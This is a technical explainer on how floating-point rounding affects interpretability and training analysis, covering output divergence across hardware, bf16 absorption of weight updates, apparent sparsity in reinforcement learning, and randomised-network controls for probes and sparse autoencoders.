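In practice, accuracy can suffer well before this floor. *Fast Differentiable SVD on GPU via Polar Decomposition* (2026) tested 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in fp32. The Gram method began to lose accuracy when the largest singular value was 100 times the smallest and had large errors at 1,000 times, while the direct methods stayed accurate. *Mixed precision thin SVD algorithms based on the Gram matrix* (2026) derives an error bound that grows with the square of this ratio (after scaling the columns to equal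 length), and computes the Gram matrix in higher precision to compensate.

Rounding error hardly affects effective dimension and stable rank, which depend mainly on the largest singular values. Whitening is more sensitive because it divides by the smallest standard deviations, which have the fewest correct digits. Computing the covariance matrix in fp64 is safer and puts the Gram floor at about 10⁻⁸.

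### The same model on different hardware

Yuan and colleagues measured how much rounding changes a model's output. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of which were reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1. Each model ran in 12 configurations, which combined two types of Nvidia GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Every run selected the most probable next token at each step, so in exact arithmetic a model's 12 runs would have produced identical output.

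For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across configurations was 9.2 percentage points in bf16, 5.7 in fp16 and 0 in fp32. With only 30 problems, 9.2 points is a little under three answers. On MATH500, a larger set, the text diverged somewhere between configurations for 99.6 per cent of problems in bf16, 86 per cent in fp16 and 5.8 per cent in fp32. (The main text of the paper gives 2.2 per cent for fp32, and an appendix gives 5.8.)

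Zhu and colleagues ran five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on three GPUs, Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300X. They asked the models 4,500 questions about medicine, law and finance and counted how often the final answer differed from the answer in an fp32 run on the H100. They also compared the last hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its logits, while forcing every run to read the same text. The table gives the range across the five models, averaged over the three GPUs.

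| Format | Changed answers | Mean squared error of the last hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8.0 to 16.5% | 0.0013 to 0.0046 |
| fp16 | 3.8 to 6.0% | 0.000026 to 0.000085 |
| TF32 | 2.0 to 3.8% | 0.000012 to 0.000049 |
| fp32 | 0 to 0.01% | 1.4 to 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A changed answer isn't necessarily worse. Zhu and colleagues found that many of the changes, especially in the more precise formats, were on questions where the model's answer was already uncertain.

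Their TF32 result also matters for runs labelled fp32, because a common attention program switches to TF32 without warning unless the user turns this off. Such runs may have only three correct digits in their attention layers. Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy, HEAL, which keeps extra bits where rounding does the most damage. It reduced changed answers to at most 0.1 per cent, but took roughly twice as long per token as bf16.

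#### Cached activations

Interpretability researchers often run a model once, save its activations and analyse them later. Khatri measured how reproducible these saved activations are in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. In bf16, changing only the batch size moved the activation at the last prompt token by a median of 1.3 per cent of its length in Llama, 1.0 per cent in Qwen and 0.5 per cent in Gemma. In fp16, the change was about eight times smaller for Llama and Qwen, as expected from fp16's three extra significand bits. In fp32, almost all Llama and Qwen activations were identical to the last bit, and Gemma's differed by less than one part in a million.

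If two versions of an activation differ by 1 per cent, their cosine similarity is still above 0.9999, so it barely reflects the shift. But the shift matters when measuring small differences. If an intervention changes an activation of length 100 by a vector of length 1, noise of length 1 reduces the cosine similarity between the measured change and the true change to about 0.7.

Khatri found that rounding noise was generally larger along principal components where the activations vary more, with a median rank correlation of 0.88. Because the noise isn't isotropic, two differences that contain only rounding noise can have a larger cosine than expected under an isotropic null.

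Zhu and colleagues report that the noise, measured as squared error, grows exponentially through the layers, while Khatri finds growth of about 1 per cent per layer. They may both be right, because Khatri divides the error by the length of the activation, which usually increases with depth.

This noise is small enough for most uses of a cache. In Khatri's tests, changing the format or batch size changed the probes' classifications on only 0.076 per cent of prompts. Nearest neighbours were less stable, with an average overlap of 0.95 between the ten nearest neighbours in two bf16 runs. The larger risk is in generated text. After 20 tokens, changing the batch size in bf16 had produced different text in 25 per cent of examples, and where the text differed, the probes' classifications changed 12.9 per cent of the time. Researchers comparing activations from two runs can avoid this divergence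 by saving the generated tokens and feeding the same ones to both.

#### Small differences in log-probability

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the probability of the chosen token varied between configurations before the text diverged. The average standard deviation was 0.002 to 0.006 in bf16 and 0.0003 to 0.0009 in fp16. For a token with a probability of 0.5, a shift of 0.004 changes the log-probability by about 0.008. If an intervention appears to change a single log-probability by 0.01 in bf16, the change may therefore be entirely due to rounding error.

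The probabilities of individual tokens can change much more. In one of their examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run. In another run, both had about 46.65 per cent, with "have" slightly ahead. The difference between two logits is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, so it was 0.125 in the first run and almost 0 in the second. Between 16 and 32, bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart, and the logits of the other tokens in the example also differ by multiples of 0.125. The logits were therefore very likely rounded to bf16, and a difference of one rounding step was enough to change the next word.

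Researchers commonly measure an intervention by its effect on the difference between two logits. With logits like these, the difference can only change in steps of 0.125, so a true effect of 0.05 would show up as 0 or 0.125. Computing the logits in fp32 removes the steps but not the errors from earlier layers. Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the weights in bf16 but doing all the arithmetic in fp32. This used 34 per cent less memory than full fp32 and kept divergence below 3.4 per cent.

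Repeating the same run is a poor way to measure rounding noise, because the result may be identical every time if the hardware, software and batch size are the same. But an intervention changes the numbers slightly, so they round differently. Running the unmodified model at several batch sizes gives a better idea of how large a difference rounding alone can produce.

### Did rounding create the large coordinates?

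Rounding errors are largest in the huge coordinates that many transformers have. Some researchers suspected that limited precision also caused these coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested this at Anthropic in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023).

Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates of the residual stream were up to 20 times larger than any other. This was a puzzle because the residual stream should have no privileged basis. If a model represents things along arbitrary directions, a strong signal should be spread over all the coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah counted a coordinate as an outlier if it sometimes exceeded 6 in size. In a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream, they found 20 to 60 outliers in a typical layer.

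Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested an explanation based on precision. Adding a small number to a large one loses the small number's last digits. A model could avoid this by keeping large and small signals in separate coordinates, and training might reward it for doing so.

The team chose kurtosis because it has a known baseline and needs no arbitrary threshold. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance, and it is large when a few values are extreme. One can draw a random direction by sampling each coordinate from a normal distribution and then rescaling the vector. A sum of such directions also has normally distributed coordinates, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so an activation with no privileged basis should have a kurtosis of about 3 across its coordinates. If one of 1,280 coordinates is 20 and the others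 have a standard deviation of 1, the kurtosis is about 74.

The team's model had a kurtosis far above 3. They then applied a random rotation to the same activations and measured again. The result was almost exactly 3, so the extreme values were tied to the model's own coordinates. (The test works in only one direction. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the basis is arbitrary, because the signals themselves could be normally distributed.)

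The first experiment ruled out layer normalisation as the cause of the outliers. Layer normalisation rescales activations and treats the coordinates slightly differently from other directions, but a model trained with a version that treats all directions alike had outliers at least as extreme.

They also used this model to test the effect of precision directly. They rotated the trained model's residual stream and adjusted its matrices to match, which would not change its output in exact arithmetic. If the model relied on keeping large and small signals in separate coordinates, mixing them should have made its predictions worse. The loss rose slightly on average, but by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

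Precision could still have mattered during training, so the team trained two more models with random rotations built in. In one, a single fixed rotation separated the residual stream from the coordinates in which all the layers compute. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

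The model with one shared rotation still had outliers, but they appeared in the coordinates used inside the layers. This is strong evidence against the precision explanation, which was about adding large and small signals together in the residual stream. The outliers almost disappeared with separate rotations, so they seem to need many layers that share the same coordinates.

By elimination, the team suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm. Adam scales the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. The team described their case against precision as the cause as strong but "not completely airtight", and they did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible.

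Two other researchers later tested Adam by training a 12-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no preferred axes. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The kurtosis rose more than 100 above the normal distribution's value of 3 with Adam and stayed at about 3 with SGD. This is good evidence that Adam causes the outliers in that model, but the experiment did not establish that the same holds for models thousands of times larger.

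### How many digits to print

A simple rule is to find the largest source of uncertainty in a value, write that uncertainty to one significant digit, and print the value to the same decimal place.

| Computed value | Largest uncertainty | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of 0.0512783 between two estimated directions | Sampling noise, 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Cosine of 0.99609375 stored in bf16 | Rounding, 0.002 | 0.996 |
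| Probability of 0.4975 from one bf16 run | Change between runs, 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Singular value of 0.0000031 in fp32, when the largest is 100 | Rounding, 0.000006 | Below 0.00001 |

The number format sets only an upper limit on how many digits of a value are meaningful. A value stored in bf16 has at most about three meaningful digits, but a value computed in fp64 may have only one if it comes from 30 examples.

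To find out how many digits are unaffected by rounding error, a researcher can repeat the calculation in a more precise format and keep the digits that agree. Runs in the same format can agree on wrong digits, because rounding error can affect them all in the same way, as it did in the study of added weight changes. The researcher should round values only in the final table, and can put the full values in a data file, because a reader who subtracts two published values may need digits that meant little in either one alone.

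## Weight changes that rounding hides or creates

Researchers usually compute a weight update by subtracting one checkpoint (a file with a model's weights at one point in training) from another. Both files contain rounded numbers, and the rounding can erase real changes from the update and add directions that training did not produce.

### Steps too small to store

Near 0.01, bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart. If a stored bf16 weight is about 0.01001 and a training step adds 0.000003, the result is much closer to the old value than to the next one up, so it rounds back to the old value. This is called absorption. bf16 absorbs every step smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and some steps up to 1/256 of it.

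In pure bf16 training, the rounded weight is the only copy, so an update too small to change it is lost. A weight of 0.01001 is still 0.01001 after 1,000 steps of 0.000003 in the same direction. Mixed-precision training avoids this by keeping a master copy of the weights in fp32 and rounding it to bf16 only for the model's calculations. Over the same 1,000 steps, the master copy moves to 0.01301. Its bf16 version stays the same for ten steps, rises by 0.00006 on the eleventh, and then follows the master copy in jumps of that size.

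Training steps are often too small to change a stored weight after rounding. Adam scales each step by the recent size of a weight's gradients, so a step is usually about as large as the learning rate or smaller. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) used a learning rate of 0.000003 for reinforcement learning, while the median weight in its five models was between 0.0098 and 0.0177 in size. About 99 per cent of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, so a lack of gradients can't explain why stored weights stay the same.

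Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, measured the effect of training without a master copy on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Of 12 open codebases, nine had a default or documented recipe that trains bf16 weights this way. When Singh trained SmolVLA at its default learning rate with all its trainable weights in bf16, rounding erased 79 to 99 per cent of the updates in each step checked. If every update had been as large as the learning rate, rounding would have left only 12 per cent of the weights unchanged, but most of Adam's updates were much smaller.

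For a larger model, π0.5, keeping fp32 weights raised success on simulated tasks from 89.0 to 97.7 per cent. At a tenth of the default learning rate, keeping them raised success from 5.1 to 80.9 per cent, although even the models with fp32 weights were undertrained at that rate. The problem was hard to see in the training loss, which at the lower rate still fell to 0.25 without fp32 weights, compared with 0.19 when they were kept.

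### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Mukherjee and colleagues reported that most parameters did not change during reinforcement learning and preference training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. But adjacent bf16 numbers are less than 0.00001 apart for weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude, so their test misses some changes to small weights.

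Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced this fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight. (They are a different team from the one that compared GPUs.) A weight $w$ that becomes $\hat{w}$ is unchanged if

$$|\hat{w} - w| \le 0.001 \times \max(|w|, |\hat{w}|).$$

Two different bf16 numbers differ by at least 1/256 (about 0.004) of the larger one, so only identical numbers pass this test. For two bf16 files, the test therefore gives the exact share of stored weights that stayed the same.

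The team compared released checkpoints from before and after whole training runs. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Others used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones.

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised | 0.6% |
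| The resulting 8B model | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Reinforcement learning | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, five versions | 36.3 to 53.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning | 91.7% |

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference in three parts. Each step of reinforcement learning keeps the model's outputs close to what they were, which limits how far the weights can move. The structure of the pretrained weights then steers the changes away from the strongest singular directions. bf16 hides the smallest changes, which makes the update look sparse. They call the sparsity a superficial artefact of the first two effects, and most of it disappeared when they raised the learning rate.

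#### The same step in four formats

In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with five reinforcement learning methods and compared the fp32 master weights with their rounded versions in the same runs. With every method, an average step changed over 99.4 per cent of the fp32 weights but only 0.6 to 0.7 per cent of the bf16 weights. For one method, GRPO, they also tried fp16 and an 8-bit format.

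| Format | Weights changed in one step |
|---|---|
| fp32 | 99.46% |
| fp16 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| fp8 | 0.07% |

Training moved nearly every weight, and almost all of the apparent sparsity came from rounding the result.

Other teams found similar bf16 figures. Miahi and Belilovsky report that about 99 per cent of weights stayed the same in each step in models from three families. In *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 1 to 3 per cent of weights changed per step in models with up to 72 billion parameters. All three teams wanted to send less data between the computers that train a model and those that generate its answers. Sending only the changed bf16 values is enough to reproduce the new bf16 weights exactly.

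These per-step figures are not comparable with the whole-run figures from Zhu and colleagues, because we can't use them to predict how many weights a whole run will change. If each step changed a new random 1 per cent of the weights, 92 per cent would be unchanged after eight steps and 37 per cent after 100. Miahi and Belilovsky compared weights up to eight steps apart and found that over 98 per cent were the same, so many changes must fall on the same weights or reverse earlier ones.

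#### How much of the sparsity comes from training?

Zhu and colleagues argue that precision alone can't explain the sparsity over a whole run, because their training software keeps its running totals in fp32. This lets small steps accumulate, but the total movement may still be too small to reach the next bf16 number, especially if many of the steps cancel.

A rough calculation shows that the learning rate alone could produce a difference as large as the one in the released models. Suppose weights near 0.01 start exactly on a bf16 number, and each takes 400 steps, randomly up or down, of 0.000001, the learning rate in the team's own runs. A weight typically ends up 0.00002 from where it started. It has to move about 0.00003 before its stored value changes, so about 87 per cent of these weights would look unchanged. At a learning rate of 0.00002, which Altaf used for supervised fine-tuning,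 only about 6 per cent would. The calculation is rough because real steps are neither random nor all the same size.

Altaf also saw extreme sparsity without reinforcement learning. In a first round of fine-tuning runs, later discarded, Altaf kept the weights in bf16 with no master copy, and 77 to 98 per cent of them never changed. With fp32 weights, at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning also favours particular weights. Zhu and colleagues compared which weights changed in five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In one layer, this overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for independent sets of the same sizes.

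However, independent sets are a weak baseline here. All five runs started from the same weights, and a small weight needs to move much less to reach the next bf16 number. A weight near 0.001 needs to move only about an eighth as far as one near 0.01. The same small weights would therefore tend to change in every run, even if training moved all weights by similar amounts. The team did find that small weights changed more often than chance would predict. A better baseline would shuffle the changes only among weights of similar size.

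The team also tested whether the model's structure causes the overlap. They rotated some of a layer's matrices in a way that leaves its output the same in exact arithmetic, then trained the model again. The overlap with the original run fell to chance in the rotated layer but stayed high in the others. They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained structure steers the updates. But rotating a matrix also changes which of its individual weights are small, so the overlap would fall even if it depended only on weight size.

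So the claim that reinforcement learning changes few weights applies mostly to weights stored in bf16. Small training steps contribute to this sparsity, and they may be necessary, because Miahi and Belilovsky found that learning rates above about 0.000005 made their runs unstable. Training may also favour some weights over others, but the overlap figures don't establish how strongly. The sparsity still matters in practice, because a model that runs in bf16 uses only the stored values. Its new behaviour must come from the weights whose stored values changed, even though training moved nearly all the weights.

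### A rounding floor for singular values

Rounding can also make an update look more complicated than it is. Suppose training adds 0.000003 to every weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. This update has rank one, and its only nonzero singular value is 0.000003 × 4,096, or about 0.0123. Suppose also that every weight has a magnitude between 0.008 and 0.015, where bf16 numbers are 0.00006 apart, and that the fp32 weights are evenly spread between neighboring bf16 numbers.

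This update changes every weight and has rank one. If someone saves the matrix in bf16 before and after it, about 5 per cent of the weights will differ by 0.00006 and the rest will be identical. The largest singular value of the difference is still about 0.0123, but the scattered jumps add noise with singular values up to about 0.0017. The difference between the saved files therefore almost certainly has full rank, with thousands of directions instead of one, and about 91 per cent of its singular values are at least 1 per cent of the largest.

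Altaf estimates which directions rounding could have produced by simulating the errors. For each weight in each checkpoint, the simulation draws a random error of up to half the gap between adjacent bf16 numbers. It then subtracts one checkpoint's errors from the other's and takes the largest singular value of the resulting matrix as the rounding floor. Altaf counts how many of the update's singular values are above this floor.

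Weyl's inequality justifies the count because it limits how far the combined rounding error of the two files, $E$, can move any singular value of the true update. The limit is $\sigma_1(E)$, the largest singular value of $E$. If the true update has only $k$ directions, its $(k+1)$th singular value is zero, so the $(k+1)$th singular value of the stored difference is at most $\sigma_1(E)$. Fifty singular values above $\sigma_1(E)$ would therefore mean that training changed at least 50 directions. A value below $\sigma_1(E)$ may still contain a real change, since the inequality only rules out rounding as the full explanation for values above it.

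In the rank-one example, the entries of each simulated error matrix have a standard deviation of about 0.000025 after the subtraction. The noise edge for a matrix of this size is 0.000025 × (64 + 64), or about 0.0032, which we use as the floor. Only the singular value of 0.0123 is above this floor, so the method finds the one direction that training changed.

#### Results for released models

Altaf calculated the floor for 12 pairs of released checkpoints. In nine pairs, 91 to 100 per cent of the directions were above the floor. The table shows some of those nine pairs and the three exceptions.

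| Update | Size relative to the weights | Entries exactly zero | Directions above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 2.1% | 97% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B instruct | 6.2% | 3.1% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 1.2% | 14.0% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 1B, preference stage | 0.4% | 38.8% | 13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement-learning stage | 0.3% | 51.6% | 3% |

Only 3 per cent of the directions in the OLMo 2 reinforcement-learning update are above the rounding floor, although its rank by the threshold count is 92 per cent of the maximum. Altaf draws no conclusions about preference training or reinforcement learning from the two OLMo updates, because they may consist of a few real directions and a large amount of rounding error.

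More than 3 per cent of the directions could be real, because the simulation can exaggerate the rounding error. It treats the errors in the two checkpoints as independent, but if a weight barely moves, both values round the same way and most of the error cancels. Suppose a weight starts exactly on a bf16 number near 0.01 and moves by 0.000003. Both checkpoints store the same number, so the measured change is zero and the error is 0.000003. The simulated error is typically about eight times larger.

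The simulation also adds a rounding error to the starting checkpoint, which may not have one. If a training stage began by loading a bf16 file, the weights in that file are its exact starting point, and only the final save introduced rounding. For weights that move by more than a few gaps, simulating two errors instead of one raises the noise floor by a factor of about 1.4. Anyone with the original fp32 weights can subtract them directly and skip the simulation.

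### Checks before interpreting a weight difference

A file's number format may differ from the one the model trained in. A bf16 file may come from a run that kept fp32 master weights, in which case small updates accumulated before the final save. An fp32 file may contain values already rounded to bf16. If so, the last 16 bits of every number are zero.

Singh read SmolVLA's code and first judged its default recipe safe, but when Singh built the training setup, 96.6 million of the 99.9 million trainable weights were in bf16. SmolVLA accepts an fp32 setting, but the setting has no effect. Printing the format of the trainable weights just before training starts takes one line of code and would have revealed the problem.

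The next check is the share of entries in the update that are exactly zero. Singh looked at 40 released versions of SmolVLA that users had fine-tuned and stored in bf16. In six weight matrices, a median of 22 per cent of the weights were identical to those in the starting model. Only 0.1 per cent matched in a model trained from scratch, so coincidence explains very little of the 22 per cent. A large share of zeros means that many weights either moved too little to register or did not move at all, and the bf16 files alone can't show which.

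A researcher should also confirm that one checkpoint descends from the other by calculating the cosine similarity of their full sets of weights. Altaf found cosines of at least 0.99 between seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Models trained for much longer on code or mathematics had cosines of 0.20 to 0.60 with their base models, so a lower value doesn't prove that two models are unrelated. For OLMo 2, the cosine was 0.00 with the wrong parent and 0.995 with the right one.

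Anyone who edits a model's weights should check that saving the model preserves the edit. Wu and colleagues' method shrinks the weaker directions of an update, which changes most weights only slightly. When Altaf applied it to Qwen3-0.6B and converted the result to bf16, the rounding error was 16 per cent as large as the intended edit at the recommended setting and 25 per cent at a milder one. Shrinking the whole update evenly by the same total amount produced an error 88 per cent as large as the edit. If such an edit has no effect on the model's behaviour, rounding may have removed most of it before the test. To find out, a researcher can reload the saved file, subtract the original weights and compare the result with the intended change.

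## Randomised networks and randomised components as controls

An interpretability method can produce a convincing explanation even of a network that has learned nothing. To check for this, a researcher keeps the architecture, inputs and method the same, randomises some or all of the learned weights, and repeats the analysis. The result after randomisation is the baseline for any claim that training created what the method found.

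### What to randomise

Researchers can remove the learned part in several ways, and each tests a different explanation for a positive result.

| Control | What stays the same | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Re-drawn weights | Architecture and inputs | The architecture and inputs are enough to produce the result |
| Shuffled weights | The exact values in each weight matrix | The sizes of the weights are enough, whatever their arrangement |
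| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The probe would fit any labels this well |
| One frozen random component | The network and the rest of the method | The method scores this well without learning that component |

A researcher can randomise a network by restoring its initial weights or by drawing new ones with the mean and variance of the trained weights. Shuffling the trained weights preserves a few unusually large values that drawing from a normal distribution would lose. Keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and randomising only the later layers tests whether the trained later layers add anything.

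Shuffled labels can't replace a random network as a control. Suppose a probe on a trained network predicts the sentiment of film reviews with 70 per cent accuracy, but with only 50 per cent accuracy on shuffled labels. The activations therefore carry information about sentiment. But if a probe on a random network also scores 70 per cent, training may have added nothing to that information.

### Saliency maps and control tasks

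*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made the test well known. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's output. The researchers replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and in a separate test trained classifiers on shuffled labels. Some methods produced nearly the same map for the random network, so their maps could not explain what the trained network had learned.

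Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a related control for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. If a probe scores 95 per cent on real parts of speech and 90 per cent on random labels, memorisation could explain most of its success.

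Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) objected that the saliency test favours some methods. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still produce large activations in the same places, and these activations tend to have a large effect on the output even through random weights. An accurate map should therefore stay partly the same. A map that looks like random speckle changes completely, so it passes the test easily even though it explains nothing. They concluded that the test should not be used to rank methods.

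### Probes on a random BERT

Méloux and colleagues gave a BERT model random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components correlated with the sentiment labels at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

These two results may have different causes. At that threshold, about one component in twenty passes even if none is related to sentiment, which is the problem the salmon study exposed. The probe's accuracy, however, may be real. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average activation contains information about which words a sentence uses, and words such as "awful" predict a bad review. This accuracy would persist with more data, but it would not show that the network had learned about sentiment.

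Méloux and colleagues propose a formal test. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ random networks and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

The test used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A trained network has to beat all 20 to reach significance at the 0.05 level, because a single tie raises the p-value to 0.095. Testing twelve layers with a standard correction for multiple tests would take at least 239 random networks. The paper says that no dead-salmon results can remain after this test, but the test only limits how often they occur, and a random network would still pass about one test in 21.

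| Probe predicts | Network | Result against 20 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Final layers about 25 standard deviations better |

For sentiment, every trained layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, so the choice of baseline reversed the conclusion. A test with 20 networks and 1,000 sentences can miss a real difference, so BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The later layers did show a growing advantage.

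For places, the random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings. Those embeddings already predicted location far better than guessing, so the comparison isolates what the later layers add. (The printed scores for this experiment are inconsistent. The text says that random layers decrease the share of variance explained from 0.12 to 0.38.)

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test to SAEs by training them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each model. One version used the original starting weights. Two others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these two kept the trained embeddings.

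To score a latent (an SAE's unit for one dictionary direction), one language model describes the texts that activate it, and a language model then uses that description to judge which marked tokens activate the latent. For Pythia-6.9b, the scores from trained and random networks overlapped. They differed more in small models, and an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer model also found that such scores separated trained from random networks.

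Heap and colleagues also included a control that should score poorly. They kept the trained network but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the token occurred, and scores dropped to near chance. The method therefore doesn't score everything highly, but a high score seems to require little more than a consistent vector for each token, which random networks also have.

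A short calculation shows how a random network can preserve structure from its input. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of concept strengths that are mostly zero and the columns of $D$ are the concept directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The directions change but the sparse list $z$ stays the same, so an SAE can still find it. In small experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

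One measure that did separate the trained networks from the random ones was the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens, which shows how widely the activation spreads. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers in trained networks but generally stayed lower in random networks, where latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

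SAE researchers gave the same explanation in a forum thread about the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* One commenter argued that single-token latents are the easiest to score because "activates on this token" is a simple rule. The commenter also cited Anthropic's 2023 control, in which an SAE on a random one-layer model found many single-token features and others that the team could not interpret.

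Heap and colleagues disagree with their critics less than the thread's title suggests. They claim that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs learned something from trained transformers, and they state that they are not claiming SAEs learn nothing. A fairer comparison would match latents by entropy, so that latents for single words are compared only with each other.

### Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

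Researchers can use a random transformer as a control to test whether an SAE's score depends on what the transformer learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the score depends on what the SAE itself learned.

#### Known features

They began with synthetic data, where the true features are known. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. A feature counted as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine of at least about 0.8 with it. The best match expected by chance would have a cosine of about 0.34.

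When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found three of 3,200) but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, explained variance was about 71 per cent. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other designs only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. By the paper's formula, the most common 8 per cent of features produce about 55 per cent of all feature activations, so an SAE loses little by ignoring rare ones.

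The baseline for explained variance in this set-up is far above zero. Take a random dictionary, choose the $k$ directions with the highest cosines with an activation, and add them in proportion to those cosines. The parts along the activation add up, while the other parts mostly cancel. If the average squared cosine is $q$, the best multiple of this sum explains a share of about

$$\frac{kq}{kq + 1 - q}.$$

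For the best 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, $q$ is about 0.078, so the share explained is 63 per cent. An SAE that explains 67 per cent does little better than this random dictionary.

#### Real activations

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. An SAE's encoder determines which latents are active, and its decoder holds the dictionary directions. The researchers compared normal SAEs with three restricted versions. The first froze the decoder at random values, the second froze the encoder, and the third let each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

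The evaluation used four measures: explained variance, interpretability, how well the single best latent predicts a concept such as sentiment (probing), and whether changing latents can edit one fact without altering others. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

The restricted versions' headline scores are close to those of trained SAEs for interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90), probing (0.69 vs. 0.72) and editing (0.73 vs. 0.72). But the probing and editing scores come from different restricted versions. The table gives the results for one SAE design in layer 12 of Gemma.

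| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matches the trained SAE on every measure, and choosing the best version separately for each measure favours the restricted ones. The version whose decoder stays near its initial values scored 0.88 for interpretability. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

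The scores also need their own baselines. Guessing scores 0.5 on interpretability and probing. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should also score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to that baseline.

In Llama, one SAE with a frozen decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing score of 0.50, yet its editing score was 0.485. The fully trained SAE of the same design had an editing score of only 0.527. Because even the trained SAE barely edits anything, similar editing scores in Llama are weak evidence that random directions work as well as learned ones.

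Korznikov and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds. Trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. With three seeds, a difference that isn't significant may still be real. These results better support the claim that the baselines come close to trained SAEs on some tests than the paper's claim that they match them.

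#### Does staying near the start mean learning nothing?

The strongest results come from the version whose decoder directions stay close to their random initial values. Korznikov and colleagues argue that these directions can't represent real features, because the chance that any of them could reach a given feature exactly is below $10^{-315}$. They infer that SAEs may score well by making small adjustments to random directions.

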